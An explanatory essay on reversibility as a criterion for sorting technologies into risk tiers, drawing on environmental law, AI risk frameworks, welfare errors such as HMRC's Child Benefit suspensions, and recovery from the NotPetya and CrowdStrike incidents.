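# Reversibility as a criterion in classifying the risks of technology

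## Risk tiers and the place of reversibility in them

Reversibility is one of the criteria that regulators, companies and environmental agencies use to sort technologies by risk. It concerns whether the people affected by a failure can get back to roughly where they stood before. Assessors weigh it alongside more familiar measures, such as how likely a harm is and how many people it would reach. The result helps determine whether a technology gets a routine check, a ban or something in between. The criterion took shape in environmental law and later spread to the rules for artificial intelligence (AI).

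A tax office might stop a family's benefit payment by mistake. A company might leak a fingerprint template, the digital record of a finger's ridges that a scanner compares with the finger. A developer might publish an AI model for download that turns out to be good at helping with serious attacks. If each error had about the same effects in its first week, such as some lost staff time, a few hundred pounds lost by somebody and some apologies, a regulator who looked only at that week would have no reason to treat them differently.

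The three cases differ in how much can be undone over the following year. The tax office can restart the payment and send the arrears. The company can delete the fingerprint template from its own server, but the customer's fingerprint cannot be changed, and whoever took the copy still has it. The developer can take down the download page but cannot remove the files already on other people's machines.

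The first error resembles a recent real case. In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began to match Child Benefit records against Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the country. It suspended 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them, about 14,000, as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, traces the mistaken suspensions to HMRC's decision to remove a check of payroll tax data from the early stages of the process, after using it in the 2024 pilot.

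HMRC could undo most of this. By January 2026 it had reinstated payments for almost three-quarters of the people it had cut off. (This share may differ from the share of claims confirmed, because reinstating a payment and confirming a claim are separate steps.) It also kept the scheme but now gives flagged families a month to reply before stopping any payment, as The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports. The repair still took work. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants during the first rollout, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), and it could not tell the auditors how long a reinstatement took on average.

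### Likelihood, severity and tiers

Engineers and regulators usually treat risk as a combination of two quantities. Likelihood is the chance that a harm occurs in some period. Severity is how bad the harm would be, in money, lives, injuries or whatever unit the assessor can defend. Multiplying the two, and adding up over all the harms a system might cause, gives the expected harm:

$$R = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

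Here $p_i$ is the likelihood of harm $i$ and $s_i$ its severity. A system with a 1% chance a year of causing a £10 million loss has an expected harm of £100,000 a year from that source.

A risk tier is a class of systems that carry the same duties because they pose roughly the same risk. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define tiers by expected harm. Their example has four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. They also insist that developers decide in advance what they will do at each level, which makes it harder to relax a threshold once a profitable model is ready to ship.

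Higher tiers require more work from a developer and leave it less freedom. At the lower tiers, filters on what a model will answer may be enough. At higher tiers, the developer may have to strengthen its security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and at the top tier it has to halt development or deployment. Caputo and colleagues also want the burden of proof to rise with the tier.

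Measures can be attached to risk tiers in two ways. Under a risk budget, the developer chooses from a menu of measures to bring expected harm down far enough. Under a fixed list, the regulator prescribes certain measures regardless of cost. A developer working to a risk budget could in principle count a better means of repair among its measures, since repair lowers severity. Under a fixed list, the developer would get credit for repair only if the regulator had included it.

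In US environmental review, actions in a higher tier require a longer document and allow more time to write it. Under the US Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, as amended to 2025, a federal agency must write an impact statement if its plans would foreseeably have a significant effect on the environment. The agency has two years to finish the statement, which can be up to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project. If the effect is not significant, or nobody knows whether it is, a shorter assessment is enough, at least at first, with a limit of 75 pages and one year. Some categories of action need no document.

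### Why equal expected harms can land in different tiers

Likelihood and severity trade off against each other. In the Oxford memo's illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. A single ceiling on expected harm would sort the cases this way if the serious harm counted for between 17 and 95 times as much as the minor one (85 divided by 5, and 95 divided by 1). So a lot depends on what goes into the severity figure, and the memo's matrix has no separate axis for whether anyone can undo the harm.

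The most obvious mistake is to misjudge how long a harm lasts. A family that loses a weekly payment of £100 and receives its arrears after six weeks is out of pocket by at most £600. If the payments never resume, the loss comes to £104,000 over twenty years. An assessor who counts only the first week's loss will rate the two cases as equal.

If assessors could count the whole loss from a technology, including the cost of repair, severity would already cover reversibility. Reversibility matters separately when they can't, because it affects how far they can underestimate the loss. Where repair is possible, its cost, plus whatever people lose while they wait, puts a rough ceiling on the damage. Where repair is impossible there is no such ceiling, and a loss that an assessor puts at £10 million could turn out to be £1 billion.

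Two harms with the same central estimate can therefore have very different margins of error. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers, sized to the measurement error in each domain, so that borderline systems are not placed in too low a tier. Under this rule, the harm with no upper limit gets the wider buffer and may be placed a tier higher, even though the central estimates match. This conclusion about irreversible harms seems hard to avoid, though the memo does not draw it.

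People can also learn from reversible errors with less harm. HMRC learned how useful the payroll check had been by wrongly stopping thousands of payments, which it could then make. A developer who learns from events that a model was too dangerous to publish can apply the lesson only to the next model.

Most AI risk tiers rest on capability evaluations, in which AI companies currently test what a model can do on set tasks. It is hard to tell from these tests how likely any damage is to be repaired, because that depends on who has the model, what they have connected it to, and whether anyone nearby can detect the damage and put it right. Caputo and colleagues want assessors to model the deployment environment and the abilities of malicious users as well as the system, partly because capability tests do not capture how much harm follows if the safeguards fail.

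### From environmental review to AI

The US National Environmental Policy Act has addressed irreversibility since 1969. It requires an agency's impact statement to cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the project would involve. Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023, narrowing the earlier phrase "commitments of resources" (US Code, 2017). Both versions concern what a project uses up, such as ore or a flooded valley, rather than the injuries it might cause. The clause requires disclosure but does not set the level of review, which depends on the significance of the project's effects.

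The best-known formula is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle concerns when to act under uncertainty and does not ban anything. States are to apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities".

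Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Read literally, this includes damage that is irreversible but slight, and almost any construction project permanently destroys something. Anyone who applies the principle therefore has to take a minimum size of damage from another source.

Five years later, European governments gave reversibility an earlier place in the process. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 97/11/EC* (1997) divides projects into those that always need an environmental assessment and those that need one only if national authorities decide so. A poultry farm with more than 85,000 places for broilers always needs one. For a smaller intensive farm, the authorities either examine the individual case or set a threshold, and both methods must take account of criteria that include the "duration, frequency and reversibility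 of the impact". Reversibility therefore helps to decide whether a project needs an assessment at all, just as it helps to decide which tier applies in a tiered system. Later versions of the list have kept it and added the expected onset of the impact.

The second group of criteria in the same list concerns location. Authorities must consider how well the area's natural resources regenerate and how much its environment can absorb, with special attention to places such as wetlands and coasts. Two identical farms can therefore be classified differently because their surroundings recover at different speeds.

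Precaution spread well beyond farms and dams. Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold note in *The Precautionary Principle* that legislators adopted closely related versions of it in national, European and international instruments across a variety of sectors. It reached AI later. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, one factor in deciding which uses to add to the high-risk list is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve AI companies that published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Those frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, whose harm is the least likely to be reparable.

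### Klinke and Renn's risk classes

In 2002, the German risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn published an early full scheme for classifying risks in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It built on work for the German government's advisory council on global change. They thought likelihood and severity alone left out too much of what people reasonably care about, so they scored risks on nine criteria.

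Extent of damage and probability are the familiar criteria, and uncertainty is how unreliable the estimates of both are. Ubiquity is how widely the damage would spread, persistence how long it would last, and delay how long it would take to appear. Reversibility is whether anyone could restore things to how they were before the damage. Equity is whether the people who bear the risk also benefit, and mobilisation is how much public conflict the risk is likely to cause.

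Klinke and Renn define a normal area of risks with modest damage, little uncertainty, low persistence and ubiquity, and high reversibility. For these risks, they consider routine regulation and a comparison of costs and benefits sufficient. A risk with an extreme score on one or more criteria falls outside the normal area, and they assign it to one of six classes, with names from Greek mythology, according to its pattern of extreme scores.

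| Class | Profile | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very large possible damage, low and fairly well-known probability | Nuclear power plants | Risk-based: shrink the possible damage, prepare for emergencies |
| Cyclops | Large possible damage, probability poorly known | Earthquakes | Risk-based: find out the probability, prepare for surprises |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Mad cow disease in its early years | Precautionary: limit exposure, do research |
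| Pandora's box | Damage and probability uncertain, but effects would be widespread, persistent and irreversible | Persistent organic pollutants | Precautionary: contain the source, develop substitutes |
| Cassandra | Damage and probability both high, but with a long delay | Climate change | Discursive: build awareness and long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Low risk by expert estimates, strong public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive: inform people and earn their trust |

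Reversibility matters most in the Pandora's box class, which also requires wide spread and long persistence. The published AI model fits this class fairly well because copies spread and last, and nobody can say with confidence what people will do with them. The leaked fingerprint template fits less well. Its loss is permanent, but it affects only one person, and the likely damage is limited. In Klinke and Renn's scheme, then, irreversibility alone does not determine how to manage a harm.

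One weakness is that the three criteria overlap. Damage that persists for centuries is nearly always irreversible, so an assessor who scores both persistence and reversibility may be counting one fact twice. The overlap is partial, since a lake can stay polluted for decades only because no one will pay to clean it.

*Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, a later paper by Klinke and Renn, applies the same criteria, classes and strategies to risks whose effects spread beyond the area where they begin. The form of their classification carries over less easily to AI. Their classes are different kinds of risk, not ranked levels, and they call for different measures. A regulator handles a Pandora's box risk with containment and substitution, and a sword of Damocles risk, such as a nuclear plant, with engineering and emergency plans. The tiers in the Oxford memo are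 ranked, so a finding that a harm is irreversible can move a system to a higher tier, but the operator cannot tell from the tier alone that the system needs containment before release.

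## What it means for a harm to be reversible

Klinke and Renn's criterion, whether anyone could restore things to how they were, is close to the everyday meaning of reversibility, but it doesn't settle what counts as reversing a harm. An official who says she can reverse a mistake may mean only that she can cancel it, while the people it hurt may expect to get their old lives back. Scientists are often unclear about the meaning too. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 articles that made substantive use of the idea and found that 74.7% gave no explicit definition.

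### Cancelling, withdrawing, restoring and compensating

Reversing a harm can mean cancelling the decision that caused it, withdrawing the technology from use, restoring the people or places harmed, or compensating them. Any of the first three can succeed while the next one fails.

Suppose a health regulator learns that one model of insulin pump sometimes delivers too much insulin. The regulator can cancel the pump's approval in an afternoon, but thousands of patients will still be wearing it the next morning. The manufacturer can then withdraw the technology by collecting every pump, but that will not help a patient who already has brain damage from an overdose. Doctors may completely restore another patient's health after three weeks in hospital, but she may never be compensated for the wages she lost. The manufacturer may also pay the brain-damaged patient a large sum, which compensates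 for the injury but does not restore the patient's health.

Compensation is easily confused with reversal because money sometimes does restore what a person lost. If a bank takes €500 from an account by mistake and returns it the next day, the customer has back what she lost. If a storage company deletes a customer's wedding photographs and pays her €500, she still doesn't have the photographs. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide for businesses, treats financial compensation as relevant to whether a harm is reversible only to the extent that it can return people to an equivalent situation.

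Courts regularly award compensation for deaths, so a harm can be compensated even when it cannot be reversed. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, blur this distinction when they write that irreversibility rules out repair or compensation.

### A benefit stopped for eight months

Suppose a welfare agency wrongly stops a family's benefit of €900 a month. After eight months it admits the error, restarts the payments and repays the missing €7,200. But in the third month, the family fell behind on the rent and their landlord evicted them.

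The agency has reversed its decision and the loss of income. It has not yet compensated the family for anything, since it already owed them the €7,200. It might add interest for the delay. If each payment was due at the start of a month and the arrears came at the end of the eighth, simple interest at 5% a year would come to €135. That would be fair interest on a loan, but it has little to do with what the family went through.

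The interim loss is what the family lost between the first missed payment and the repair and did not get back through the repair. It includes the meals they skipped and the months they spent in a hostel or on relatives' sofas. If they eventually find a home as good as the old one, the time they spent without such a home is part of the interim loss. If they never do, the loss of the old home is a lasting harm that paying the arrears has not repaired.

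Most of the harm in this case came from the delay. The family was short of €2,700 at the start of the third month, and that sum would probably have kept them in their home, but five months later €7,200 could not. Principle 24 of the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, covers this kind of case. Under it, companies that cannot deal with all their harms at once should start with the most severe, or with those that a delayed response would make "irremediable".

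The eviction also makes it hard to rate harms by type alone. Khan and Prithula rank eleven categories of harm by irreversibility, apparently on their own judgement, with environmental harm as the least reversible and financial harm as the most. A stopped benefit is a financial harm, but they list displacement under physical harm, the third least reversible category. If an eviction counts as displacement, one clerical mistake led from the most reversible category of harm to one of the least reversible in three months.

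### A definition and its parameters

For the purpose of assigning risk tiers, a harm is reversible if someone can restore the people affected to an equivalent position within a stated time and at a cost that someone will pay. Otherwise it is irreversible, even if those people receive money as compensation. To apply this definition, an assessor has to decide what the baseline is, which people count, how close to the baseline they must be restored, by when, and who pays.

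Suppose a similar flat nearby becomes available six months after the eviction, and the agency pays the €3,000 deposit. An assessor who requires the household to be back in a comparable home within a year, at the agency's expense, can call the eviction reversible. Changing any one of these requirements can change the verdict.

| Parameter | Setting under which the eviction is reversible | Changed setting | Why it is no longer reversible |
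|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The family's position before the error | The position they would be in by now without the error | The mother left a training course that she would have finished |
| For whom | The household as a whole | Each member separately | The daughter changed school and missed exams that she cannot retake within the year |
| How fully | A similar flat nearby | The same flat | Other tenants live there |
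| By when | Within a year | Within three months | No flat is free for six months |
| At whose cost | The agency's | The family's | The arrears went on debts, and they cannot raise the deposit |

Lawyers and advisers differ over the baseline. The United Nations guide uses people's situation before the harm. Shift, an organisation that advises companies on human rights, says remedy should aim for the situation people would have been in had the harm not occurred. When the United Nations' International Law Commission drafted a rule on restitution between states, it chose the situation before the harm, partly to avoid having to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened. The Commission could use this narrower baseline because its draft entitled the injured state to full reparation in any case, so compensation could make up the difference.

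For a middle-aged person in a steady job, the position before a harm may be nearly the same as the position they would be in now had it not happened, but the two diverge quickly for young people. A university that wrongly rejects an applicant and admits her a year later has put her back where she stood before, but she is a year behind where she would have been. An assessor who uses the earlier position as the baseline will tend to understate harms to anyone whose life was about to improve.

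The time allowed for recovery can matter even more. Buhr and colleagues mention two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The loss of a glacier that would take 500 years to grow back is reversible only on the ethical horizon. Buhr and colleagues found that the timescale was missing or unclear in 18.7% of the articles they reviewed, so readers could interpret the same finding in opposite ways.

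### Whether anything is reversible

An old objection to this distinction is that it is empty, because nobody can ever reverse anything. Uffink, in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law*, notes that the physicist Max Planck took the second law of thermodynamics to express the irreversibility of all natural processes. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives an everyday version. Because time runs one way, a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can have the oil at the time it would otherwise have arrived.

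When assessors ask whether a harm is reversible, they want to know whether people can regain an equivalent position. Sunstein observes that a destroyed refrigerator is gone forever. Its owner, though, may have a similar one by the next day, having lost a day's use and perhaps some milk. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the destruction can't be completely undone, but this matters less to assessors if she can replace the refrigerator.

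The objection is right about the day's use and the milk. They are interim losses, and almost every harm that people call reversible includes a small loss of this kind. Reversibility must therefore be a matter of degree. Sunstein suggests thinking of a continuum of cost, in which people can restore even lost forests, sometimes at moderate expense and sometimes at prohibitive expense, but cannot restore some other losses at all.

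The definition includes a deadline and a budget because people could arguably undo nearly any harm with unlimited time and money. A harm is not reversible for its victims if the repair would take longer than they will live, or if nobody will pay for it.

### Duration, severity and likelihood

Whether a harm is reversible depends on whether someone could restore the people affected to their earlier position, not on how long the harm lasts. A false entry might stay on a credit record for six years even though a clerk could correct it in ten minutes. If the police wrongly hold a man on the day of his mother's funeral, he may be free by the evening, but he has missed the funeral. Khan and Prithula treat irreversibility and duration as separate attributes for this sort of reason, although they regard harms that are both long-lasting and irreversible as the gravest.

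A harm can also be irreversible but slight. Sunstein's example is the loss of a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but rarely matters to the person who loses it. By contrast, a payroll failure that leaves a million workers without wages for a weekend is severe, but the employer can reverse most of the harm by paying them on Monday.

Some schemes treat reversibility as part of severity. Under the Guiding Principles, a company judges the severity of its effects on human rights by their scale, scope and irremediable character, meaning how grave they are, how many people they affect and how far those people can be restored to their earlier situation. This works well enough if the assessor does not count irreversibility again under a separate heading.

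To judge the likelihood of lasting harm, an assessor needs both the chance that the harm occurs and the chance that the repair works. Suppose a system has a 2% chance each year of wrongly cutting off a given household, and caseworkers restore the household's position nine times out of ten. The chance of a lasting harm is then 0.2% a year, but the chance of an interim loss is still 2%. An assessor who reports only the smaller figure will leave out most of the people who suffer a loss.

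### Definitions from philosophy, economics and law

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term. For each sense, he identifies what the term applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. Planck's claim about natural processes uses the thermodynamic sense. In medicine, *The nature of diseases* links irreversible change to diseases from which patients do not fully recover. In economics, an investment is irreversible if the investor cannot recover its cost.

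Manson's question about evaluation matters in practice. Establishing that a surgeon has removed a kidney requires no value judgement, but deciding whether the patient's position is equivalent to her old one is partly a judgement about what matters in her life. She and the surgeon could agree on every medical detail and still give different answers. The parameters for the baseline and for how fully people must recover involve judgements of this kind, which an assessor makes even when leaving the parameters unstated.

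In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system". He describes it as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and whether a substitute exists for what was lost.

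Verbruggen's revoking costs change over time, as they did in the benefit case. In the second month, the agency could have put everything right with €1,800. By the ninth month, it needed €7,200 in arrears, a €3,000 deposit and a vacant flat. Verbruggen treats revocability as a property of the action and measures it by these costs, once the assessor has decided what would count as a substitute. An agency can therefore revoke a decision by changing one line in a database, while the resulting harm remains expensive or impossible to reverse.

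People are likely to disagree about whether a substitute can reverse a loss. In Verbruggen's account, the answer depends on how much weight they give to a thing's function and how much to its strict identity. Most people want a flat for its function, so another of the same size near the same school will do, but a family that has lived in one house for four generations may not accept a substitute.

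The weak point in his definition is the word "system". Engineers can measure the performance of a power grid, and ecologists can measure that of a lake. It is less clear what counts as the system when the harm falls on a person. The benefit system returned to full performance on the day the agency resumed the payments, so an official could truthfully report that it had recovered while the family was still in a hostel.

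Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have two different ideas in mind. The economic idea concerns sunk costs. A firm cannot recover money it spends on advertising, and it gets back much less than it paid when it sells its office computers, whereas someone who buys bonds can usually resell them. Sunstein uses this idea to argue for paying to keep options open while information is missing. The idea is of limited use for defining reversible harm, because it measures what the decision-maker cannot recover. A company that scraps €100,000 worth of faulty fingerprint scanners has made an irreversible investment even if the scanners never hurt anybody.

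Sunstein's other idea of irreversibility is the loss of something unique. When people call the loss of a species irreversible, they mean that nothing else is valuable in the same way, so no amount of money or number of other species would be equivalent. He does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable. A government could still reasonably give one up, but it should not record the money it receives in return as restoring what was lost.

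The Guiding Principles serve a more practical purpose, as a standard for businesses, and are not legally binding by themselves. The United Nations guide defines "irremediability" as any limits on the ability to restore people to a situation at least equivalent to the one before the harm. Read strictly, "any limits" would include the spoiled milk, so the term makes sense only as a matter of degree. The commentary on the principles helps a little, since it treats severity as relative to the other harms the company has identified.

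In the guide, remedy covers more than restoration. It includes restitution and rehabilitation, but also apologies, fines and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. An apology may matter a great deal to a victim, and a fine may deter other companies, but neither restores the victim to their earlier situation. A victim can therefore receive several of the listed remedies even when the harm is irremediable.

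### Death, lost years, fingerprints and extinct species

Death is the clearest case of an irremediable harm, at least for the person who dies, whatever deadline or budget an assessor chooses. Sunstein gives the example of air pollution that kills 200 people a year. The deadline and budget still matter for the survivors, since a pension can restore a widow's household income, though not her husband. An assessor who applies Verbruggen's functional measure carelessly could conclude that an employer has reversed the harm by replacing a dead worker, since this restores the performance of its system. When the loss is a person, the assessor should give full weight to strict identity.

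Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it, and that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. Suppose a court cancels a man's conviction and frees him after he has spent ten years in prison for a crime he did not commit. The court has ended the harm if it is described as imprisonment, but nobody can undo it if it is described as the loss of ten years of his life, and this interim loss makes up most of the harm.

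A sensible approach is to count a harm as reversible only if the interim loss, meaning what the person loses before restoration, stays within a limit. A night in a cell might fall within the limit, and ten years in prison surely would not. Eight months without a benefit might or might not, depending on what happened to the household in the meantime. Compensation does not settle whether a harm is reversible. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable if what people can do about it is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. The freed prisoner may say that the money made up for everything or for nothing, and an assessor has no good way to check.

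A leaked fingerprint is a permanent loss by the standard of strict identity, because the customer cannot replace her fingerprint or make it secret again. She can still regain the access it gave her, for example by unlocking a door with a card or passcode instead. But a new door card will not help her much if her bank, employer and government all accept only fingerprints. The company that leaked the fingerprint can buy a different lock and resume normal business, so assessors have to say whose position they are assessing.

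Extinction looks like death on a larger scale. Buhr and colleagues use it to illustrate "categorical" irreversibility, where no reversal is possible at all, as opposed to "relative" irreversibility, where people could not reverse a change on the timescales that concern them. (They also put heavy water pollution in the categorical group, which seems doubtful, since people have cleaned up some very dirty rivers.)

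Stored DNA can make it unclear whether an extinction is irreversible. Suppose a laboratory produces living calves from the frozen cells of the last few animals of a grazing species. The loss would be partly reversible by Verbruggen's functional measure, provided enough animals eventually lived in the wild and grazed as the old herds did. Someone who valued the species as something unique might accept the new herd as its continuation, or might see it as a copy. The new herd would not reverse the deaths of the original animals, and it would have little genetic variety and no older animals to learn from.

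Until a laboratory has restored an extinct species from frozen tissue, keeping the tissue provides only a chance of restoration, at an unknown cost and date. If the deadline for restoring the species is twenty years and nobody has offered to pay for the work, an assessor should record the extinction as irremediable. If the deadline is two hundred years, it is much harder to judge whether the extinction is irremediable.

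## The infrastructure that recovery depends on

Frozen cells can bring back a lost species only if somebody also has a laboratory, suitable land and a good deal of money. Whether an ordinary error can be reversed also depends on what is available locally, so the same mistake with the same technology can be reversible in one place and irreversible in another.

Suppose two welfare agencies use the same software to check claims, and a faulty update stops 1,000 valid payments at each of them on the same morning. Agency A tracks the number of stopped payments and notices the jump within two days. Staff use its logs to identify the claims the update affected. They switch the update off, reload the previous week's payment file and send the missing money by the eighth day.

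Agency B keeps no such count and learns of the problem from complaints after seven weeks. By then the software has overwritten its earlier decisions, so staff have to write to every claimant and wait for replies, and some of the affected claimants have moved. The agency pays the arrears after nearly five months, too late for the families whose landlords have evicted them.

The two agencies ran identical code, so an assessor who tested only the software would have given both the same reversibility score, which would have been wrong for at least one of them.

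### Five links

To undo an error, people have to detect it, trace whom it affected, stop it, restore what those people lost, and provide redress for whatever is not restored. A failure at any of these steps can leave someone with a lasting loss. Each step needs its own recovery infrastructure, meaning the technical and institutional tools for undoing a harm.

| Link | Infrastructure it needs | Agency A | Agency B |
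|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Monitoring, audits, a complaints line that somebody reads | 2 days | 50 days |
| Tracing | A log of each decision, current addresses | 1 day | 60 days |
| Stopping | An off switch, and staff with the authority to use it | 1 day | 5 days |
| Restoring | Backups, spare machines, trained staff, cash | 4 days | 30 days |
| Redress | Appeals, lawyers, courts, a compensation fund | 30 days | 200 days |

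Detecting errors is easy to neglect because an anti-fraud programme counts a wrongly stopped payment as money saved until the claimant complains. Claimants who do not speak the language well, or who assume the agency must be right, may never complain.

The order of the links can vary. Agency A could have switched off the update before it knew whose payments had stopped, and this is usually wise, since each day of delay adds victims to trace. Redress nearly always comes last and depends least on technology. A good backup can restore a payment file in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether the agency owes a tenant compensation for her eviction.

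### The arithmetic of the chain

Suppose each of the five links holds with probability 0.9, and whether one holds has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five hold is

$$P = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

So a recovery that depends on five fairly reliable links fails about four times in ten. For it to succeed 90% of the time, each link would have to hold about 98% of the time.

The same calculation shows that an agency should spend money on its weakest link. If all five links hold 90% of the time, making one of them perfect raises the chain's reliability only from 59% to 66%. But if tracing works just half the time and the other links still hold 90% of the time, the chain holds 33% of the time, and raising tracing to 90% nearly doubles that. An agency with excellent backups but no record of whom it has harmed should therefore spend on keeping records rather than on improving its backups.

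The multiplication is only valid if the links fail independently. If each link fails in 10% of incidents but no two ever fail in the same incident, the chain holds 50% of the time. If the links always fail together, it holds 90% of the time. So when failures tend to cluster, 59% is too low.

The larger danger is that the 0.9 may be too high. Operators tend to estimate it from ordinary days, when staff restore the occasional file that someone deleted by accident. But recovery depends on how often the link works after the system has broken, and whatever broke the system may have broken the link too. If restoration works 90% of the time on ordinary days but only 30% of the time after an attack on the whole network, and the other four links still work 90% of the time, the chance of a full recovery from such an attack is $0.9^4 \times 0.3$, or about 20%.

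Duplicate backups have a related problem. If three copies each fail in 10% of incidents and their failures are independent, all three will fail together in one incident in a thousand. If all three are on the network that the attacker has entered, they may fail together nearly as often as a single copy does. Detection can fail in the same way. An agency that uses the same AI model to decide claims and to audit the decisions will probably miss the model's consistent errors, because the model will repeat them in the audit.

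### The recovery window

Even a chain in which every link holds can finish too late. The recovery window is the time within which a correction must be complete if the harm is to be undone. If the links follow one another, their durations add up:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{trace}} + t_{\text{stop}} + t_{\text{restore}} \le W$$

$W$ is the window, which is 60 days for a tenant whose landlord will evict her after that long without rent. Agency A needs 8 days for the four links in the formula, and Agency B needs 145. The sum excludes redress because money for bank charges can still be useful to her after the 60 days. It would include redress for someone who needs a court order to stay in her home.

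Agency B could not solve the problem by hiring more staff to restore payments. Even if it cut that step from 30 days to one, it would still need 116 days. Detection and tracing account for 110 of those days, so it would have to speed up both.

Slow detection can also make a later step in recovery impossible. Many organisations keep each backup for a fixed period and then overwrite it. If Agency B keeps its backups for 30 days and discovers the fault on day 50, every copy it still has contains the fault, so even a working backup system cannot undo the error.

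An agency can miss a 60-day window in many cases even if its average correction time fits within it. If an agency takes 44 days on average to correct an error, with a standard deviation of 20 days, and the times follow a bell curve, about one case in five will take longer than 60 days. HM Revenue and Customs could not have compared even its average time for Child Benefit with the window, because it had no average to give its auditors.

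### When the repair tools run on the system that broke

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk kept control of its ships but lost the systems for booking cargo and letting lorries through terminal gates. Three days later it was still expanding gate services at several ports, according to BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*. The containers had not moved, but the company could not easily tell what was in them or who should collect them.

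After the NotPetya attack, Microsoft broke the encryption on Maersk's computers, but staff would have had to decrypt each device separately, which was impractical at that scale, as Maersk's former security chief recalls in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). Maersk instead reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to its chairman, as ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports.

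New machines are of little use without a record of who may log in and what each person may do. On a Windows network, servers called domain controllers hold this information. A large company runs many of them, which copy their records to one another, so the failure of any one causes little trouble. But malware that travels over the network can reach all the copies through the connections used to update them.

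Maersk seems to have recovered its records from a single domain controller in Ghana that was disconnected during the attack. The story is plausible and often repeated, but BTW Media cautions that it comes from a journalist's reconstruction, not an official forensic report. If it is right, only one of Maersk's many copies of the records was out of the attack's reach, and nobody had planned for that copy to be offline.

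The rebuild took ten days. Maersk's chairman said such a job would normally take at least six months, and that volume fell by only 20% while the company worked almost entirely without computers, according to CIO Dive. The episode cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million, most of which is best seen as interim loss and repair costs. An assessor should be wary of citing this recovery as proof that a similar company could do the same, because the rebuild might have taken much longer without the copy in Ghana.

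A faulty software update can cause serious disruption even if it is withdrawn quickly. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells software that watches computers for attacks and receives frequent updates over the internet. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, at 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that the fault had by then hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Hospitals and airlines were among the organisations seriously disrupted, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

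Withdrawing the update protected every machine that had not yet received it, but did much less for machines already caught in the loop. CrowdStrike's usual means of repair ran on the broken computers themselves, which had to start and stay connected to the internet long enough to receive a correction. *CrowdStrike failure* describes the far longer list of steps, including manual reboots, that CrowdStrike published for these machines.

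CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors, the programs it installs on customers' machines, were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Stopping the fault took a little over an hour, but restoration took up to ten days. The share of crashed machines repaired by each date was probably lower than these percentages, which include sensors on machines that never crashed.

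Repair time depended heavily on the customer. Suppose a hospital group has 6,000 looping machines, 20 technicians and a repair that takes 15 minutes. The work would take 1,500 hours, or 75 hours per technician, which is nearly two working weeks. A small clinic with three such machines and a technician on site would finish in about 45 minutes, while one that relies on a visiting technician might wait a week. If the disks are encrypted, the technician may also need a recovery key for each machine. A company that stores those keys on a server caught in the same loop has to repair that server first.

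### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Maersk and the customers of CrowdStrike mostly needed to get their machines working again. Recovery is harder when an institution has harmed people, because they live with the effects while they wait. The Dutch tax authority spent years wrongly reclaiming childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents. Officials could annul each decision with a letter, but the government has spent money on repairing the damage every year since 2020, and the work is still going on.

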